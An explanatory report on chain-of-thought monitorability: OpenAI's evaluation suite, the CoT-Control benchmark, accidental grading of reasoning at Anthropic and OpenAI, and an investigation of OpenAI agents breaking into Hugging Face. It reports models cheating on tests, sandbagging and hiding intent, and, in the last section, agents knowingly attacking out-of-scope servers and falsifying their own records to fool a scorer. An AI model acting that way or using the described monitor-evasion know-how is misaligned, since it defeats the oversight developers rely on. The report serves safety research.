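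Companies have made the most progress on publishing results. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to report, as part of a standard release, how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. They checked disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 against five indicators. All three companies fully reported the monitor's gain but only partly reported the other four indicators: outside access to reasoning and architecture, legibility, faithfulness, and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss.

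The companies also define and measure these things differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Outsiders can rarely reproduce the scores without access to the raw reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, from September 2026, focuses on the threat Korbak ranked highest. It proposes that companies regularly report, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow reasoning that never appears in the text. The proposed measure is opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps.

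Progress on the joint paper's third recommendation, to let the results affect decisions, is harder to see. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Davies and Bearman note that the disclosure attracted a lot of scrutiny and conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

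## Measuring monitorability with OpenAI's evaluation suite and the CoT-Control benchmark

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers for standard evaluations of monitorability, few of which existed. OpenAI published a suite of them that December in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at several universities released CoT-Control, a narrower benchmark that tests whether a model can shape its chain of thought (CoT) when instructed to. A model that does this well might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its CoT, so a lower score is better.

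### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or relied on a hint. A good result therefore requires the model to write down the relevant information and the monitor to understand it. The suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds, spread over 24 task settings.

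In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer. OpenAI borrowed the idea from earlier work, including Turpin and colleagues' tests with biased prompts.

A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance. For example, if only two theorems lead to the answer to a maths problem, a model that answers correctly must have used one of them, and the monitor has to work out which. The test depends on the list being complete, because a model may find a solution that the experts missed.

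In an outcome-property test, researchers can check the behaviour itself. For example, if a coding task is impossible to solve honestly, a model that passes the task's tests must have cheated, and the monitor should flag it. If the task does have an honest solution, a model clever enough to find it will be wrongly counted as cheating. Outcome-property tests come closest to measuring what a developer wants from a monitor, because a monitor that can recognise a theorem may still miss sabotage.

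### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Suppose a model cheats in 900 of 1,000 runs on impossible coding tasks. Monitor A flags every run without reading it. Monitor B reads the chains of thought, catches 720 of the cheats and clears 90 of the 100 honest runs.

| Invented example | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs cleared | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
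| Monitor B | 720 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 81% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

Monitor A is useless, but it has the higher accuracy because most runs in this set are bad. If most runs were honest, a monitor that never flagged anything would also have high accuracy.

OpenAI therefore uses g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes as the true positive rate (recall) times the true negative rate (the share of harmless runs that the monitor clears). A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25, so only scores well above 0.25 mean much.

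The metric does not depend on how common misbehaviour is, so it is suitable for comparing models but a poor guide to a monitor's workload. Monitor B wrongly flags one honest run in ten, so most of its flags would be false alarms when misbehaviour is rare.

Intervention tests need a variation on the score, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks answer B in 20 percent of attempts without a hint and in 50 percent with one. By the calculation that Bürger and colleagues also used, the hint must have caused at least 60 percent of the B answers, though nobody can say which ones. *OwlSight* (2026), a paper on CoT monitors that adopts OpenAI's scoring, gives a formula that amounts to this:

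true positive rate = share of hinted B answers that the monitor flags ÷ share that the hint must have caused

The maximum is 1. If the monitor flags 45 percent of the B answers, its true positive rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint. If those are 0.81 and 1, the true negative rate is 0.9, and g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

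### What the chain of thought adds

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final outputs. OpenAI called most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable", though not perfectly.

A separate test by METR suggests how much a model's reasoning helps monitors. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning for the test. An agent had to complete a software task while secretly doing a side task, such as copying a line of text into a file. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5 percent of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught an average of 52 percent of runs without its reasoning and 80 percent with it. METR's opening summary puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, but its detailed results support 28. Reading Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning helped much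 less, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it, or because monitors already caught that model very often. The test was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR had not tried to get the agents to conceal their reasoning as well as they could.

OpenAI also found that models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor. After a model had answered, its researchers asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This made monitoring easier, especially when the model had thought only briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question and not the new chain of thought, evidently because the reasoning revealed more than the reply did. OpenAI called these results preliminary.

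The clearest exception was Scruples, a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low. This fits the distinction between necessity and propensity, since agreeing with a user takes little reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning had not yet done much harm

Korbak and colleagues had worried that more reinforcement learning would make reasoning harder to read. OpenAI checked two of its own frontier training runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. It acknowledged that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

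Xiong and colleagues at Harvard found a similar pattern in two small open models, of 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, but it depended heavily on the training data. They trained each model on different subjects for 800 steps. The table shows the average change in g-mean² up to the best score within the first 300 steps, and the average change after it.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
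|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat overstated because they use the best score in the period. Training the larger model on science reduced its monitorability on code. Monitorability did not reliably increase with capability, and a developer who watches only benchmark scores would miss a decline in monitorability.

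Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains. Monitorability rose as the models' outputs became more uniform and as the models paid more attention to the prompt, but not because their answers depended more on their reasoning. A rising g-mean² may therefore mean that a model mentions hints more consistently, not that it has a greater need to write out its reasoning. They also found lower monitorability on harder test questions, which counts against the hope that difficulty makes models write down the relevant thoughts. However, most of their tests used hints, and a model can use a hint without much reasoning even when the question is hard.

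### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A larger model does more computation for every token, so it has more opportunity to reason internally. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models using a hundredfold range of computing power for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems. It then varied how long each model thought and compared monitorability at equal capability.

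Instead of running a large model that thinks briefly, developers can run a smaller one that thinks for longer, reaching about the same capability with reasoning that is easier to monitor. Suppose a large model solves a set of problems with 500 tokens of reasoning each, and a smaller model needs 5,000 tokens each to solve as many. The smaller model gives the monitor ten times as much text to read and does less hidden computation per token.

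However, the smaller model needs more computing power to answer, and using that extra power to let the large model think for longer would usually have given slightly more capability. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax, a term Delaney and colleagues had used more broadly for whatever is given up to preserve monitorability. OpenAI thinks developers may have to accept this tax as they deploy models where mistakes matter more.

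The evidence for using a smaller model with longer reasoning in place of a larger one is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so a smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also did not account for the extra time users would wait.

### Releasing the tests and repairing them

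On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for calculating g-mean². In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) said they wanted other developers to start reporting their models' monitorability too. OpenAI also added results for the full suite to its existing system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The release corrected a statistical mistake in the intervention tests. For each problem, OpenAI samples a model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. If the intervention has no real effect, chance still produces an apparent positive effect about half the time. The original method kept every problem with an apparent positive effect, so it could penalize a monitor for missing an influence that did not exist. The new method uses 60 percent of the samples to choose problems with a clear effect and the rest to calculate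 the score, so the same chance variation can no longer both get a problem into the test and inflate its result.

The new method changed one worrying finding. In a frontier training run, monitorability had seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. With the new method, fewer than 10 percent of the problems qualified after about step 600, too few to report a score, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and there was little to detect. The apparent fall was an artefact, but the corrected results do not show whether monitorability held up.

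Selecting problems this way also makes models harder to compare. An intervention may change one model's behavior but not another's, so two models' scores can be based on different problems.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows that interpreting the results still takes a lot of judgement. On average, GPT-5.4 was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 and slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2. It did much worse than GPT-5 on the Anti-Scheming and Memory tests, and OpenAI's staff read samples to find out why. In the Memory test, the model often openly used a hint in its reasoning and the monitor flagged it, but the grader found no effect on the final answer and counted the flag as an error. In the Anti-Scheming test, the monitor looked for anything suspicious, while the grader looked for one particular failure.

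OpenAI stopped using both tests until it could repair them. It published the bad results, and its explanation of the Memory test is convincing, which weakens the suspicion that it withdrew the tests because its new model did worse on them. Flawed grading may not fully explain the results, though, because GPT-5.4 also wrote much shorter chains of thought than GPT-5 on both tests, and shorter chains are usually harder to monitor.

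OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was about as monitorable overall as the earlier GPT-5 models, but OpenAI concluded that two declines in monitorability were genuine. Both involved health questions. In one, the monitor tended to mistake an answer the model had merely considered for the one it chose, although monitorability remained high at 96 percent. In the other, the prompt included the patient's own diagnosis. The model discussed the diagnosis warily, often wondering whether it was a trap, and did not visibly cite it as evidence. Yet across many samples, the model was more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer when the prompt included it. The monitor interpreted the chain of thought sensibly, but this influence did not appear in it.

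### Can a model control what it writes?

A monitor could also fail because a model deliberately keeps its intentions out of its chain of thought. This is hard to test directly because current models seem to have little reason to evade monitors. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues therefore measured whether models can follow simple instructions about their reasoning.

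CoT-Control contains 14,076 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software bug, with an instruction to leave something out of the chain of thought, add something to it or change its style. A model might have to reason about genetics without the word "chromosome", or think only in lowercase letters. The score, called CoT controllability, is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

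Models were bad at controlling their chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its chain of thought 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.9 percent for similar instructions about its final output. The models failed even though they understood the instructions. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation. It used the word, noticed the mistake ("Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already") and then used it four more times.

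The published score ranges for the 13 models differ. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives 0.1 to 15.4 percent for current frontier models, while The Decoder gives 0.1 to 36.1 percent. The 36.1 percent score is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year old by then, so OpenAI probably did not count it as current. The table includes the three OpenAI scores from Nishimura-Gasparian's (2026) research note for METR.

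| Model | CoT controllability |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.1% |

The score rose almost sixfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but in the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI describes the controllability of all three models as similarly low. GPT-5.2 controlled only 0.2 percent of its chains there, and GPT-5.4 only 0.3 percent. The results can differ because those figures are for chains 10,000 characters long, while 15.4 percent is an average over chains of different lengths, and an instruction such as avoiding a word is harder to follow in a longer chain.

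Comparing chains of equal length shows whether a model has become better at control. The overall average is more relevant to someone running a monitor, who has to deal with short chains too. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point probably mean little. For example, OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2 scored 0.5 percent on chains of 50,000 characters, higher than on the shorter ones, although control should get harder with length.

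### What raises and lowers control

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, though the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning, harder problems and reinforcement learning all reduced control. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with 7 billion parameters, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues saw declines after reasoning training in four model families.

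They also found that a model had less control over its chain of thought when it needed that reasoning to answer correctly. If this holds, it is encouraging for monitoring, because a model would be least able to disguise its reasoning when planning something difficult. But they tested this only on Claude models and considered the evidence insufficient for a clear conclusion.

Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised controllability by up to 4 percentage points. Automatically optimised prompts also raised it for the instructions they were designed for, but helped little with new ones. Nishimura-Gasparian found that a small amount of additional training had a larger effect, raising the average score of four open models from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. Controllability may therefore be easy to increase, although nobody has shown that the increase from training made the models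 harder to monitor.

A commenter on the CoT-Control summary thought SHADE-Arena would be a more realistic test. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. The commenter said the success rate had risen from 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. One of the researchers replied that a model may fail such a test because it is unreliable or honest, so failure doesn't show that it can't control its reasoning. The researcher also argued that a model unable to avoid a single word is unlikely to manage a more complicated deception.

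That argument is plausible but not conclusive. Another commenter worried more about a model steering its reasoning towards respectable excuses for its actions than about it avoiding forbidden words. The researcher expected this to be harder than avoiding a word, but CoT-Control does not test it. A model may also have had more practice at writing justifications, which are common in human text, than at thinking in capital letters.

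Monitoring can still fail in other ways when a model scores low on CoT-Control. GPT-5.5 had less control over its reasoning than GPT-5.4 at equal length, but it did not mention the influence of patients' self-diagnoses in its reasoning.

Both sets of results cover models up to early 2026, before OpenAI reported a substantial decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warned that models might recognise its evaluations as tests, and that the results might not carry over to real misbehaviour. As models misbehave less often in tests, monitors also have less to detect. CoT-Control did not include any model that was trying to hide its own goal.

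Researchers also don't know why controllability is usually low. They suggested GPT-5.1 might score higher than GPT-5 because it learned to adjust how long it thinks, which could give it other kinds of control over its reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one researcher proposed that Anthropic might have put optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of its earlier models, but stressed that this was only a hypothesis.

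## Accidental grading of the chain of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the software that scores its models during training see their chains of thought. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May. Both companies had meant to leave this reasoning ungraded so that their models would not learn to hide their intent, as a model had in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

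Letting a grader see the chain of thought does not always put pressure on it, since a program that only runs unit tests gives the same score whatever the chain contains. The danger comes mainly from graders that are language models. If one is scoring a spreadsheet and can also read the thought "nobody will check column F, so I'll guess", it may well take off a point. Training will then slightly favour chains that leave out such remarks, even if the model still guesses.

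### Anthropic's error

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily and offered to a small set of customers. The error affected about 8 percent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and maths environments. In some cases a preference model received the reasoning as input. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives the 8 percent figure only for Mythos Preview.

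In its description of the error, Anthropic does not explain how the error arose, how staff found it or what they changed. It redacted some of the content to protect intellectual property, but it concedes that this and other mistakes reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate bug that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

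Anthropic says it does not know whether the 8 percent error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, and its test results are mixed. On SHADE-Arena, the test with a hidden side task, the success rate in runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0 to 3.8 percent. On a second such test, Mythos Preview did about as well as Opus 4.6. Rewording its reasoning did not make it worse at maths, so it was probably not reasoning in code on those problems.

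None of these results isolates the effect of the error. Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6, which could explain the rise on SHADE-Arena. Opus 4.6 is also a poor baseline because it was trained with the same bug.

The error did limited damage to Anthropic's safety case because the case relied on only a weak claim about the chain of thought. Anthropic claims that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not reasoning about it through a long series of steps. It does not count on a model to reveal harmful intentions in its reasoning. Redwood Research expects training against the chain of thought to affect a model's tendency to write things down much more than its ability to reason without writing. If so, Anthropic's claim still largely holds despite the error.

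### OpenAI's investigation

Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised the company for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders had been given the chains of thought.

*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, whose authors include Korbak and Baker, describes what OpenAI found. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI's new detection system may prevent a repeat.

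OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. It first compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the chain of thought and had slightly different prompts, so seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores.

OpenAI then checked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. The second check is more persuasive because it compares two versions of the same model, but OpenAI did not run it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

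OpenAI ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments applied grading pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

### What Redwood accepted and what it doubted

According to the review, OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern about deploying these models that the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders, but a small one could still matter over a very long training run.

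Redwood Research points out that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3 percent of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could easily miss a 1 percent disagreement caused by the chain of thought. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and a grader that marks it down only in those cases. The grader would then mark down 15 trajectories in every million. (Redwood's review gives ten times as many, which would be right for 1 percent.) During training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI's monitorability score would not reveal this if the rest of the reasoning stayed the same.

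Whether so little pressure is enough to damage monitorability depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the grader's access to the reasoning mattered in 1 percent of the affected 1.5 percent, that would still be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood considers it plausible that this is more training than in almost all published research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI's experiments partly address this objection, but a model might stop making rare remarks about its goals much sooner than it changes its general tone.

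The review estimates a roughly 3 percent chance that the accident suppressed remarks of this kind. If it did, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful act, because the model would need to reason about it in writing. But developers would lose an earlier warning that the model had goals nobody intended, and they might pass the problem on by training later models on its outputs.

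Redwood Research also asked for a more sensitive measurement, the average difference between scores given with and without the chain of thought, relative to how much rewards varied during training. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it still made some claims without sharing the evidence. For instance, staff told the reviewer that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not say why. According to the review, the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

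### Pressure when nobody grades the reasoning

Redwood Research suspects that other kinds of pressure matter more than either accident and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing direct grading.

One is spillover from graded answers to the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. The 2025 joint paper had warned of this. Yan and Hewitt cite Drori and colleagues, who found that supervising outputs alone can obscure the chain of thought, and Hadida and colleagues, who found that the effect can spread to tasks outside the training set.

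Claude models may be particularly exposed to this spillover. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text resembling its private reasoning in replies to users. Training does grade those replies, so the model may learn to make such text agreeable and then do the same in its chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses, without offering measurements, that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of spillover rather than the accidents.

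Models can also inherit the effects of old training. Anthropic first teaches a new model to reason by training it on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones. This lineage includes models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company that stops grading chains of thought could therefore still see the effects several generations later.

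A technical training setting may also affect whether a model's chain of thought matches its behavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told open models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to cheat anyway. Their chain of thought matched the cheating in one run, but not in another that added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Perhaps the penalty discouraged open talk of cheating because the original model rarely wrote such things. But this compares only two runs, and the researchers call their investigation preliminary.

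### Rewards that contradict the instructions

In Yan and Hewitt's experiments from October 2026, models learned to break word limits, favour answers by Gemini and write faulty code. The experiments show that a wrong reward can make a model's reasoning uninformative even if no grader sees the reasoning.

To check whether the reward caused this, Yan and Hewitt trained each model twice from the same starting point, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one. Both versions received the same test prompts, so the monitor could not succeed by noticing that a model had mentioned a planted hint. On average, 5 percent of outputs from the models trained with the correct reward counted as cheating, compared with 87 percent from those trained with the faulty reward.

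In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check. Monitorability also stayed low on average when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward for long answers no longer openly contradicted it. It rose for one of the three models, because that model listed many topics to cover and the monitor could infer that a long answer was coming.

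Their remedy, reward description training, has four steps:

1. During the first training run, save the model's outputs and rewards on 50 separate questions every ten steps.
2. Choose the five questions on which rewards varied most, and have another language model write eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour.
3. Keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward when it appears in the prompt.
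4. Start a new run with that description in half of the prompts. Train the model to produce the resulting text without seeing the description, so that it learns to state the aim unprompted.

The table shows the effect, averaged over the three models. Both metrics are versions of g-mean², where 1 is a perfect score. The first measures how well the monitor can spot cheating, and the second measures how well it can tell which reward the model trained on.

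| Task | Spotting cheating: before | After | Identifying the reward: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging answers | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

Coding improved much more on the second measure partly because of how the researchers defined cheating. Their definition requires a model to pass some tests, so the monitor is penalized for flagging one that writes "We need to produce buggy solution" and then fails every test. Other false alarms were real mistakes by the monitor. In the judging task, it flagged some correctly trained models because they had learned to say that they were ignoring the quality of the answers.

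The method needs a second training run, and the description may be its most useful product. One description read, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." A developer who read this could correct the reward. Training a model to repeat the description makes more sense when the developer cannot fix the reward or does not know which of many environments is faulty. The experiments also used rewards that were deliberately wrong throughout a task, whereas a real training run might contain a few bad environments among many good ones.

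### Whether haste was to blame

There is no direct evidence that hurried training caused either company's error. Redwood Research speculates, "wildly" by its own account, that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, complexity was a cause, and speed also contributed if it led the company to add environments faster than it could check them.

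*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists the exposure of reasoning to grading alongside other lapses at Anthropic, including training on misaligned behaviour and running agents without monitoring. It also describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic noticed only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. This suggests that the company's checks were not keeping up with its work, but mistakes at one fast-moving company cannot show that a slower one would have made fewer.

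Preventing the errors would have taken little work, which counts against blaming speed alone. Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger Anthropic bug in a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such bugs would have taken a couple of person-weeks. A random sample of 100 grader inputs would have had an over 99.9 percent chance of including at least one from the affected 8 percent. The chance would have been about 78 percent for an error affecting 1.5 percent, and only about 1 percent for one affecting 0.01 percent. Catching rare errors requires an automatic test, such as changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes.

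Priorities may explain the accidental grading better than the schedule does. Redwood Research notes that preserving readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, and extra time would not have helped with Opus 4 if nobody had decided whether to protect its reasoning. But caring about the problem was not enough to prevent it, since OpenAI had publicly warned against grading chains of thought and still did so by accident.

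Redwood Research expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more of their development to AI systems, which may miss problems that nobody has told them to look for. It argues that Anthropic's processes are not reliable enough for the rate of progress the company expects. Taking two weeks to build a check would have slowed development very little, while a much longer delay without a check could have left the bug in place.

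## The Hugging Face break-in, an investigation that relied on written reasoning

In July 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its grading error, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of models' ability to exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents began to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private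 code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already publicly available.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Both reports draw heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The written reasoning was very useful for explaining the attack, but it did nothing to prevent it because OpenAI had no system for monitoring these agents' reasoning as they worked.

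### What the investigators could read

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board.

Until the last visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered only from the larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

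OpenAI had deactivated the main model and blocked access even for its own researchers, so nobody could rerun it, ask it about its choices or study its internal states. The transcripts were the only evidence of how it had reasoned.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In each ExploitGym task, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it.

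The agents then had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how this scorer worked in records of other ExploitGym runs. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag.

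Fortune (2026) gave a simpler explanation in July, reporting that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

To test the motive, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour and tag each attacker with every reason it gave.

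| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI reader had to choose a main motive for each attacker, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The two motives also overlap, since an agent might want another agent's transcript for either purpose. OpenAI's account could therefore be right about a sizeable minority of the attackers.

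The tags also record only what an agent wrote, which may not be a faithful account of why it acted. An agent that has just read hundreds of messages about the scorer may repeat them even if they didn't motivate it. But the agents' behaviour also fits the scorer explanation. They already had the flags, and some gave up their own chance of passing a task to run experiments on the scorer and share the results.

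### What actions alone would have shown

Hugging Face had to work from the intruder's actions, without reading any of its reasoning, but still learned a good deal. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and identified the intruder as an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model was behind it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, concluded that the agent was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously, and was not trying to break things.

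OpenAI could also show from the tasks alone that agents had been driven to the message board by ones its models had never solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet they included 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The board itself was another source. Its messages were in writing, but they were actions rather than private reasoning, and the investigators would have had them even if the agents had reasoned silently. The evidence divides roughly like this:

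| Question | Actions and messages | What the chains of thought added |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach, and when? | Most of the answer | Little |
| How did they coordinate? | Most of the answer | Why an agent accepted an assignment |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Strong hints, from messages about the scorer | Individual agents' reasons for joining |
| Did they know it was off limits? | Little | Many wrote that it was |
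| Whom did they want to deceive? | Falsified records, but no clear target | Mainly the automated scorer |

The written reasoning helped most clearly in showing whether the agents knew they were exceeding their limits or had misunderstood the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but carried on after noting that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of the task.

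The chains of thought also showed that one agent noticed the attack, judged it malicious and stayed out. Its actions alone would have looked much like those of an agent that had never noticed. A log of actions could show that no agent alerted a human, but investigators needed the chains of thought to learn that between three and six had briefly considered it.

Actions alone would have been most misleading about the falsified records. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering was directed at the automated scorer, although the tampering itself looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to escape human notice, such as a harmless-sounding description on a malicious file. Targeting the scorer is less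 alarming than plotting against the staff, but an agent that can falsify its record for a scorer can also do it for a person.

### Where the record was weak

The agents tried to change the record of their actions but not their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its chain of thought. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, though they say the idea could equally have come from the ExploitGym paper. If OpenAI's training policy was the reason, it protected the most informative part of the evidence.

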